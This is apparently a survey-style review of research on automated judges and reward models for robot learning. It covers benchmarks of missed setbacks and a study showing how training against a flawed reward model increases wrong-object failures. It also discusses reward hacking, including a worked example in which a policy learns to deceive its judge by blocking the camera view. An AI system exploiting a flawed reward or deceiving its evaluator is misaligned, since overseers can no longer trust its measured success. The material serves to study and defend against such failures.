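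Two recordings show the models' errors more directly. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models continued to give high rewards. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate. The rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures hardly helped. Adding video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10 per cent, but only when the prompt also included an example of the reward at each moment of a failed run. These examples came from human ratings of the same tasks, so people must already have recorded and judged such failures before GVL can be prompted to recognise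 them.

The automated judges' errors might come from the cameras' failure to record forces, touch or sound, rather than from the lack of failure data. Tian and colleagues respond that people judge these runs accurately without such signals. But the RoboArena evaluators ran the robots themselves and may have noticed more than the cameras recorded.

### Ranking finished runs

RRM-Bench-1K, from November 2026, tests both final scores and scores given during a run. Liang and colleagues built it from 1,117 videos of learned policies performing 52 tasks on five kinds of physical robot. Some videos show the same run from different cameras. All the failures happened naturally.

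Annotators divided each instruction into conditions and marked when each one became true or stopped being true. A program turned these marks into a reference score for every moment. If a robot puts a cube in the tray and then knocks it out, the score rises and then falls.

The study includes 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised, such as Robometer and RoboReward. Seven are general VLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The other is Jev 1.14, a model that chooses between fixed answers.

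Many of the automated judges were good at picking the best of several finished runs. In 28 tasks whose runs differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice.

Final scores can also be used to select runs for a training set. All of the runs in Robometer's highest-scoring tenth were fully complete. The share was 93 per cent in RoboReward's top tenth and 87 per cent in GPT-6.1 Sol's, compared with 47 per cent in a random selection.

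### Missing setbacks during a run

The same models did much worse at detecting setbacks. Liang and colleagues compared the reference values at one-second intervals and found 17,381 changes, of which 1,702 were decreases. For each change, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction.

General VLMs answered in two ways. They either received two neighbouring frames and said whether the later one was closer to the goal, or received the whole series and gave every frame a score from 0 to 100. In the table, F1 combines the share of reported falls that were real, P, with the share of real falls that the evaluator detected, R:

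F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Evaluator | Input | Reported falls that were real | Real falls detected | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two frames | 33% | 36% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Whole series | 74% | 24% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two frames | 26% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Whole series | 70% | 24% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Two frames | 29% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Whole series | 69% | 20% | 0.30 |
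| VLAC-Cut | Its own format | 28% | 27% | 0.27 |
| Robometer | Its own format | 18% | 26% | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | Its own format | 21% | 4% | 0.07 |

A model can rank finished runs well and still miss setbacks because a ranking uses only the final scores. If one run ends with the cube in the tray and another with the cube on the table, final scores of 0.9 and 0.5 rank them correctly, even if the second score never dipped when the cube fell. The difference at the end of the runs is also larger and easier to see than most changes within one second. RoboReward's five grades are enough to separate complete runs from incomplete ones, but its score stayed the same at 73 per cent of the changes.

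The annotators' method of giving credit probably makes the evaluators look somewhat worse than they are. The annotators gave provisional credit during an attempt and removed it if the attempt failed, which accounts for 863 of the 1,702 falls in credit. An evaluator that gave no credit until the attempt succeeded would have none to remove, but the test would count this as a missed fall. Another 704 falls followed a physical setback, either a dropped object or a failed release.

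When shown only two frames, the general VLMs detected more setbacks but also reported many false ones. All seven reported fewer of both when shown the whole series. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing neighbouring frames with the rest of the video as context. Larger versions of the specialised models did little better than smaller ones, so the researchers expect more improvement from training on real failures that annotators have labelled by cause than from increasing model size.

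### Four misleading cases

Liang and colleagues also selected recordings in which the robot's apparent progress differs from its actual progress. In the first case, the robot makes the right movement without the intended effect. One robot made the motion of watering a plant, but the plant got no water. They plotted nine evaluators' scores for this run. Six, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

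In the second case, the robot breaks a condition of the instruction. When one robot released a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. The reference score fell 54 times after an object went to the wrong place. General VLMs given the whole series detected at most 6 per cent of these decreases, compared with 12 to 39 per cent of those after drops and failed releases. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback in any task.

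Liang and colleagues counted how many of the 34 failed runs from these two cases received a final score at or above the median for completed runs of the same task. Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, gave one such score, GPT-6.1 Sol gave two and Claude Opus 5.5 gave four. VLAC-Cut gave 17, although it was the best of the specialised models at detecting falls from one camera. A laboratory therefore has to test final scores and scores during a run separately.

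The third case is an achievement that the robot later loses. In one run, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf, and the reference score dropped to zero. Five of nine evaluators removed nearly all the credit they had given, but VLAC-Cut and another model, PRIMO-R1, ended with higher scores than before. Robometer detected 55 per cent of all such losses, VLAC-Cut 15 per cent and RoboReward none. These percentages are uncertain because there were only 66 losses, in seven runs.

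In the fourth case, the camera doesn't show what the judge needs to see. A robot put a bottle opener in a drawer while the camera on its wrist faced the front of the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished run 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. Of 26 evaluators, 24 did worse on rises and falls with obstructed views than with clear views of the same moments.

No evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient. In 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general VLMs, when comparing two frames, still reported progress at 55 to 99 per cent of the changes, partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models scored the whole series, their scores stayed almost constant, which is more sensible when the view contains no evidence.

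More camera views can make an automated judge more accurate. On runs with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it compared all three views. This joint comparison also did better than a majority vote over the model's separate answers for each camera, so the model was combining information from the views. Jev 1.14 did not improve with the extra cameras when it scored the whole series.

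### Why agreement with time is a weak test

Developers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores rise in the order of the frames in a successful video. This measure is called value-order correlation:

VOC = correlation between (v₁, v₂, …, v_T) and (1, 2, …, T)

where v_t is the model's score for frame t of T. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. In a successful demonstration, the robot usually gets closer to its goal as time passes, so a good progress model should have a high VOC.

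A rule that ignores the images can also have a high VOC. Liang and colleagues tested v_t = t/T, which scores each moment by the fraction of the run that has elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of every evaluator, although its value never drops after a setback and every finished run gets the same score. RoboReward had a VOC of 0.81 but detected only 4 per cent of falls.

Some models may learn to track elapsed time, because developers often use t/T as the correct progress score for demonstrations. The scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than they followed the reference in most runs that had a setback or ended incomplete. Tian and colleagues raise a related objection to VOC, that a robot can make steady progress and still knock over a bowl on the way.

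The test for rises and falls also has a weakness, because 90.2 per cent of the changes are rises. A program that always answers "rising" has an F1 of 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls, or 0.474 on average. That average is higher than those of 9 of the 18 specialised evaluators that used a single camera. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results for falls separately and showing the results of the clock and the always-rising program next to those of every model.

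### Changing the instruction

If two instructions mean the same thing, a judge should give a run the same score under both. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of physical robots and 21,673 paraphrases. Rewording the instruction could change the progress score substantially and even change the verdict from failure to success. The problem was worse for paraphrases that differed more from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. *GridWM-Judge* reports similar instability in simulated grid worlds, where harmless changes to the wording, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn can alter a VLM's verdict.

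Jeung and colleagues found that specialised reward models were much more stable than general ones. A stable judge can still be inaccurate, for example if it labels every run a failure.

A judge's score should also change when the meaning of the instruction changes. Liang and colleagues took moments at which a robot had finished one part of a longer task, and compared scores under the full instruction with scores under one that covered only the finished part, which should be higher. General VLMs that were given the whole series scored the finished part higher in 68 to 90 per cent of comparisons, but four specialised models from the Dopamine family did so in only 29 to 38 per cent. Some specialised models may therefore be stable under rewording partly because the instruction has little influence on their scores.

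## What policy training does to a judge's errors

FailBench and RRM-Bench-1K test judges on completed runs. During training, the policy changes in response to the judge's scores, so the runs change too, and an error that was rare at the start can become common. Luo and colleagues' *CriticHack*, from October 2026, follows this process in detail. It trains policies on fixed reward models and uses simulator truth to find out what the policies learned to do.

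### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test runs. In another 14.1 per cent, it failed the task and pulled the upper drawer further out. It failed in other ways in the remaining 68.7 per cent, and in most of these runs it made little progress.

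Luo and colleagues then trained this policy for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. The only reward was Robometer's estimate, based on eight video frames, of the probability that the robot had completed the task by the end of the attempt. They also trained the same policy with a reward computed from the simulator's true state, which increased with how far open the middle drawer was at the end, up to the required 54 millimetres. The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, averaged over five training runs for the first and last rows and three for the others.

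| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer pulled out, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer, published reward rule | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator truth | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

With simulator truth as the reward, only success clearly increased, since the other change, 1.6 points, is within the margin of error. With either reward model, success and wrong-object failures rose together, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen the policy improve. The last column also counts runs in which the robot opened both drawers, which the simulator records as successes.

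Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more training runs each for Robometer and simulator truth. Over all eight runs per reward, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with simulator truth (p = 0.0002). The starting policy, the task and the training algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

The published rule in the second row rewards progress at every step and ends a run when Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In related drawer runs, the probability passed that threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. *Robometer* reported wrong-object errors in RoboReward but none in its own model during training on a physical arm. The drawer results show that Robometer can make the same kind of error in a different scene.

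Luo and colleagues also took a second starting policy, which had already trained on both reward models, and compared its runs from the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Of the new wrong-object failures, 189 had previously been other kinds of failure and only 45 had been successes. Training also turned 302 of the other failures and 50 wrong-object failures into successes. It had mostly replaced unproductive runs with purposeful ones, some of which went to the wrong drawer.

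The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues tested the first starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a real cabinet, with 120 trials per condition and no further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and to 10.0 per cent after training on simulator truth. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with simulator truth. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain.

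### How a good overall score hid the error

Before training, Robometer looked like a good judge of this policy. Luo and colleagues measured its accuracy with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

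Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the 512 initial runs. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Here there were 72 of them among 424 failures, so λ = 0.17 and

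0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The many failures with little progress were easy to recognise and dominated the average. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Robometer came closer to that extreme on the second starting policy's runs before and during training, where its overall AUROC was 0.813 but its AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372. Of the 16 highest-scoring runs, 13 were wrong-object failures.

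Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction for stored videos. Robometer's scores fell almost to zero when the new instruction was "pick up the cup", so the text did affect its output. But when the instruction asked for the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while runs that had pulled out the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward ranked them in the same wrong order. Both models respond to the kind of task, but they don't reliably connect the words "middle" and "top" to the right drawer.

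### Which outcomes become more common

Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the runs it replaces, even when successes score higher still. Luo and colleagues derive this from a standard formula for training with a limit on how far the policy may move. Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the initial policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's mix of runs has moved from the old one:

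KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) ln(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

The sum covers every possible run τ. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one run to another can't improve the total. The quantity r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must therefore be the same for every run. Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

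where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each run keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

The effect on the drawer policy is easy to approximate with the mean reward for each outcome and β = 1.

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward | Share × exp(reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.260 | 18% |
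| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.822 | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while low-scoring failures become less common. This can happen even if Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

Using class means only approximates the paper's formula, which averages exp(r/β) over the individual runs in each class. If half the runs in a class score 0 and half score 1, their mean is 0.5. With β = 1, exp(0.5) is 1.65, but the average of exp(0) and exp(1) is 1.86. Luo and colleagues therefore reweighted all 512 runs individually and chose β to match the increase in Robometer's score during training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, over eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can't predict behaviour that the initial policy never showed, which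 may be one reason the prediction for wrong-object failures was too low.

When β is large, the formula reduces to the rule that an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average for all runs. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so by this rule they become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, identified the same condition in language models, where training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with a user's mistakes.

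When β is small, the highest scores matter most, and success can fall. On the second starting policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.70 on average, successes 0.63 and other failures about 0.13. The same approximation gives these shares:

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| β = 0.1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
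| β = 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Success rises at first, then collapses as wrong-object failures replace it. Luo and colleagues saw this collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise for its actions. In two training runs that strongly favored high-scoring patterns, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. With the simulator's ground truth as the reward, the same procedure reached 54 and 58 successes.

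A judge's errors can do more harm when it chooses among more actions, even without any policy training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy proposes N actions and the system carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. A larger N led to more safe completions when the predictions were perfect, but when they contained errors, it widened the gap between predicted and actual reward, which could cancel the gains and increase safety violations.

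### Outcomes that compete with each other

The rule depends on which runs an outcome can replace. In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position. If it learns to choose the other position more often, it stacks one cube more often and the other less often, so wrong-object stacks directly replace successes, or the reverse.

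Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever of the two similar red cubes was in the second position. When the decoy was there, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would become more common, and the share of such stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent. Wrong-object stacks disappeared when simulator truth was the reward.

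When the two cubes swapped places, the correct cube was in the preferred position. Robometer training then eliminated wrong-object stacks, which had made up 18 per cent of runs. It also eliminated them in a third arrangement, where the policy trained with both a red and a blue decoy. Success reached 88 per cent in the swapped arrangement and 84 per cent in the third. The researchers had predicted both results as well.

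The same reward model and initial policy gave opposite results when two cubes swapped places. After the swap, wrong-object stacks disappeared even though they also scored well above the average run, at about 0.52 compared with 0.34. They disappeared because correct stacks scored higher still, at 0.73, and the two behaviors competed.

### A check before training

The rule uses only runs of the initial policy, so a laboratory can apply it before any training. Luo and colleagues describe the check in four steps:

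1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each run a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they can replace.

The check took 128 to 512 runs in the main simulated studies, while training a policy once took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a physical robot a person can label one such batch by hand. The prediction was correct in all nine studies in which the researchers updated the whole action-generating network, and they made seven of those predictions before training. On videos of the physical robot's initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and all runs an average of 0.10, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

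The check requires someone to know which failure to look for. If nobody had separated the wrong-object failures from the rest, it would have shown only that failures score low on average. The initial policy also has to make the mistake often enough to measure, and a person has to decide which runs to compare it with. If Luo and colleagues had compared the wrong-object stacks with all runs after the cubes swapped places, they would have predicted an increase. The nine studies cover two tasks and come from one team, so it isn't yet clear how often the check would fail elsewhere.

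### Putting the other objects back

When a reward model is rejected, the reward itself has to change, because gentler training alone is not enough. Luo and colleagues change it by removing the visual evidence that earns the undeserved score. After a run, their program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames that Robometer would receive. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, leaving the arm and the named objects where they were, then re-renders the frames and gives them to Robometer.

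In a wrong-object run, the arm now appears to have moved without opening anything further. The average score for such runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Other failures averaged about 0.20. With these means and β = 1, the formula gives

| Outcome | Share × exp(reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.317 | 24% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.171 | 13% |
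| Other failure | 0.839 | 63% |

Wrong-object failures now become slightly rarer than the initial 14.1 per cent. In the actual training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, much as they did with simulator truth. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had led to 69 per cent wrong-object stacks, the repaired reward led to none, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical cabinet, policies trained with the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials, against 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

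Two further tests show that the repair works for the expected reason. Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so redrawing alone does not explain the improvement. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre also failed on the drawer task. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 initial successes, so almost all of them earned no reward under this rule, and successes fell to 25 of 512 after training.

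The repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw a scene, and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides real damage. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer, the program would stand the glass up again before the image reached Robometer. Nor does the repair help with errors about the named object, such as misjudging a cube that the gripper is still holding above the tray.

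Luo and colleagues tried two other remedies. They subtracted the score for the instruction "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. A small classifier trained on 384 runs with simulator labels raised success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit. However, the classifier works for only one task and needs the outcome labels that a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

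### Failures that a better policy leaves behind

A judge can also become less reliable when the policy never learns from it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm put a 4-centimetre cube in a tray. The policy was a simple program that randomly chose settings such as how high above the tray floor to lower the cube and whether to let go. It made 100 attempts per round. The researchers then fitted the distribution of settings to only the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, which made similar settings more likely in the next round.

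The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a general VLM that received the final image from a low camera in front of the tray. Its answers did not affect the main experiment. Guan and colleagues recorded how often it accepted a "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 millimetres above the tray floor. They compared the trained policies with two controls, one that never changed and one refitted to all its attempts, good and bad. The table gives averages over 20 training runs.

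| | No learning | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Runs that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers below the tray rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Runs that end in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on true successes made the policy much better and reduced the number of undetected hovers. But the judge missed half of the remaining hovers, up from less than a third.

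The height of the tray's rim, 20 millimetres above the tray floor, explains most of the change. When the bottom of the cube is above the rim, the front camera shows a gap between cube and tray. When it is lower, the tray's wall hides the gap, and the cube looks much as if it were resting on the tray floor. In a separate test with 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. With a camera directly overhead, it accepted none of the low hovers. It did worse with an oblique camera, accepting all 160 low hovers and 85 of the high ones.

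The judge hadn't changed. It accepted 86 per cent of the low hovers without learning and 90 per cent after training on true successes, and about 5 per cent of the high ones in both cases. Training had raised the proportion of low hovers among those that remained. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift, meaning a change in the kinds of failure that reach a fixed judge.

They separate the number of missed failures from the judge's ability to detect them with the identity

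m = b × c

where b is the share of runs that end in a hover, c is the share of hovers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of all runs that end in an accepted hover. Each group had 10,000 runs. Without learning, 1,592 were hovers and the judge accepted 497 of them, so m = 0.159 × 0.312 = 0.050. After training on true successes, 175 were hovers and it accepted 86, so m = 0.0175 × 0.491 = 0.0086. The fall in b far outweighed the rise in c. For someone who uses the robot's work, m matters most. For someone who relies on the judge to find the few remaining failures, c does.

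More than half of the rise in c came from refitting alone. Acceptance rose by 10.3 points when the researchers refitted the policy to all its attempts, and selecting true successes added another 8.6. The initial policy chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 millimetres, but the fitted distribution put more weight on low heights. The policy used the same height distribution whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release the cube lower probably also lowered its hovers.

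Some hovers also persisted because the program capped the probability of releasing the cube at 98 per cent, and the trained policies reached that cap in every round. A neural network policy might not have such a cap, and the height of its hovers might not be linked to the height of its successful releases. Guan and colleagues designed this experiment after seeing earlier results and used only one judge, task and camera, so it shows that coverage shift can happen but not how common it is.

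The check before training uses the initial policy's failures, and a judge that rejects those may still accept the different failures of a better policy. The 2017 reward models trained only on early human labels had a related problem.

### When the judge chooses the training data

Guan and colleagues also let the judge choose which attempts the policy learned from. They tested eight settings, combining two judges, two tasks and two cameras. To separate the number of errors from their pattern, they compared each judge with a shuffled version of itself. If the judge had accepted 10 of 30 failures, the shuffled version accepted 10 of the 30 at random, and verdicts on successes were shuffled in the same way. The shuffled version therefore made as many errors on each batch as the original judge, but its errors no longer depended on what the images showed.

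The table gives the final results for five of the eight settings and the type of failure the researchers chose to track in each.

| Judge, task and camera | Tracked failure | Failures, judge | Failures, shuffled | Success, judge | Success, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, tray, front | Cube behind tray | 15.4% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, tray, oblique | Hover, or cube on the edge | 16.0% | 10.0% | 83.4% | 88.2% |
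| Qwen3.8 27B, stacking, oblique | Hover | 5.6% | 2.0% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, stacking, oblique | Hover | 5.6% | 2.4% | 85.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, tray, front | Hover | 3.2% | 3.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |

The judge's own pattern of errors clearly did harm in the first four settings, most obviously in the first, where a cube behind the tray can look as if it were inside when seen from the low front camera. In an earlier test, Qwen3-VL had accepted all 17 such images. Because the judge consistently accepted these failures, attempts that ended behind the tray kept entering the training data. In the fifth setting, which matches the main experiment, the pattern made almost no difference, and the differences in the remaining three were too small to be sure of.

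The shuffled comparison is imperfect because the two versions produce different policies after the first round, and later batches can contain different numbers of errors. It still supports the distinction between random and systematic errors that applied to human raters. A policy can learn to repeat a mistake only if the judge rewards it consistently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) concludes from 58 studies of language models that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

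Training on a biased judge's choices usually reduced even the type of failure that the judge was known to miss. In an earlier version of the experiment, seven settings had such a failure type, and in six of them it became rarer than at the start, by 2.2 to 14.6 points. In the seventh, which used Qwen3-VL, the tray and the front camera, it became more common by 7.8 points.

Adding a second camera was the most reliable protection. When the program accepted an attempt only if the judge approved both views, final success was between 93.8 and 97.4 per cent in all eight settings, close to the 97.0 per cent reached with simulator truth. Raising the threshold was riskier. In one stacking setting, a threshold of 0.995 accepted only about a third of the successes in the test images, and final success fell from 91.4 to 72.8 per cent. False negatives usually do less harm than false positives, as Lin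 and colleagues found, but a judge can reject so many successful runs that the policy has too little to learn from.

A policy can also exploit a judge's errors about the order of events in a task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested simulated reward models with built-in faults, including one that rewarded a later part of an instruction when the earlier parts were still undone. This fault trapped the learning program in a cycle of useless actions. Programs that received no reward for following instructions did better than those whose reward contained false positives. The nut-assembly policy of Gumbsch and colleagues had a similar problem with rewards that came too early.

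A judge's fault can affect some scenes more than others. In the restricted version of their experiments, where the policy chose among 24 noise patterns, Luo and colleagues compared Robometer with LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures rose significantly in all five drawer settings with Robometer and in none of the six with LIV. In stacking, wrong-object stacks rose with LIV in all four settings with a blue decoy and in none of the four with a nearly red one. With Robometer, they rose in none of the five settings with the blue decoy and in two of the five with the nearly red one. Testing with only one decoy would therefore have missed one reward model's failures with the other decoy.

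### Low error before training and good policies after it

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between judges' accuracy and policy success, which suggests that a laboratory can choose a judge by its error on recordings. However, Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), for the result that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning a large gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best possible one.

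The reason is that prediction error is an average over a set of recordings, while training can move the policy towards runs that were rare in that set. Suppose an untrained policy in the cube task succeeds in 5 per cent of its runs and holds its hand in front of the cube in 0.1 per cent, which makes it look as if it had finished. The judge gives successes 0.8, the deceptive runs 1.0 and everything else 0. The correct scores would be 1, 0 and 0, so its mean absolute error is

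0.05 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.011

The judge's AUROC is 0.999, so it would do well in any ordinary test. By the formula for KL-regularised training, β = 0.2 gives a policy that succeeds in 71 per cent of runs and deceives the judge in 4 per cent. With the same judge but stronger training (β = 0.02), the policy deceives it in more than 99 per cent of runs by holding the robot's hand in front of the cube.

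Lee and colleagues' correlation is compatible with this, because their judges were all versions of one model. More training on the same tasks probably reduced many kinds of error together, including those that a policy could exploit. *Robometer* similarly reports that, of three versions of its model, the one that ranked recorded LIBERO runs best also provided the rewards from which policies learned two new LIBERO tasks fastest. Both comparisons measured only success, which also rose in the drawer experiment.

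A judge that ranks every run correctly still gives a policy little to learn from if all the scores are nearly the same. In experiments with language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the gain from training correlated strongly with how much a reward model's scores varied across the initial policy's outputs, and that accuracy alone sometimes didn't predict the gain.

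Luo and colleagues' rule is more specific than a general measure of accuracy. Across 26 settings of the restricted experiment, the changes it predicted in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the actual changes. These predictions used the known increase in reward after training, which a laboratory wouldn't have in advance. A simpler measure, the gap between the average score of wrong-object runs and that of all runs, doesn't need this information. In the five drawer settings with Robometer, this gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual change, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Five settings are too few to give either correlation much weight.

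*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a theory of how far training can safely move a policy from its initial behaviour. It assumes a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. The paper defines reward hacking as maximising the proxy and ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the initial one. It proves that a penalty for moving away from the initial policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

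The usual penalty compares the actions that the two policies would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action, because a small change in actions can lead a robot into very different situations. Their penalty worked better than the usual one in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language models, but they did not test it on robot arms.

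By this definition, the drawer policy trained on Robometer wasn't hacking its reward if the true reward counts only success, since success rose by 10.2 points. If the true reward also subtracts as much for opening the wrong drawer as it adds for a success, the 10.9-point rise in wrong-object failures slightly outweighs the gain. The guarantee covers only what the true reward includes, so it doesn't cover wrong-object failures unless the true reward penalizes them.

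Keeping the policy closer to its starting point would have reduced the benefit along with the harm. Luo and colleagues tested the second starting policy after every ten rounds of Robometer training. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points.
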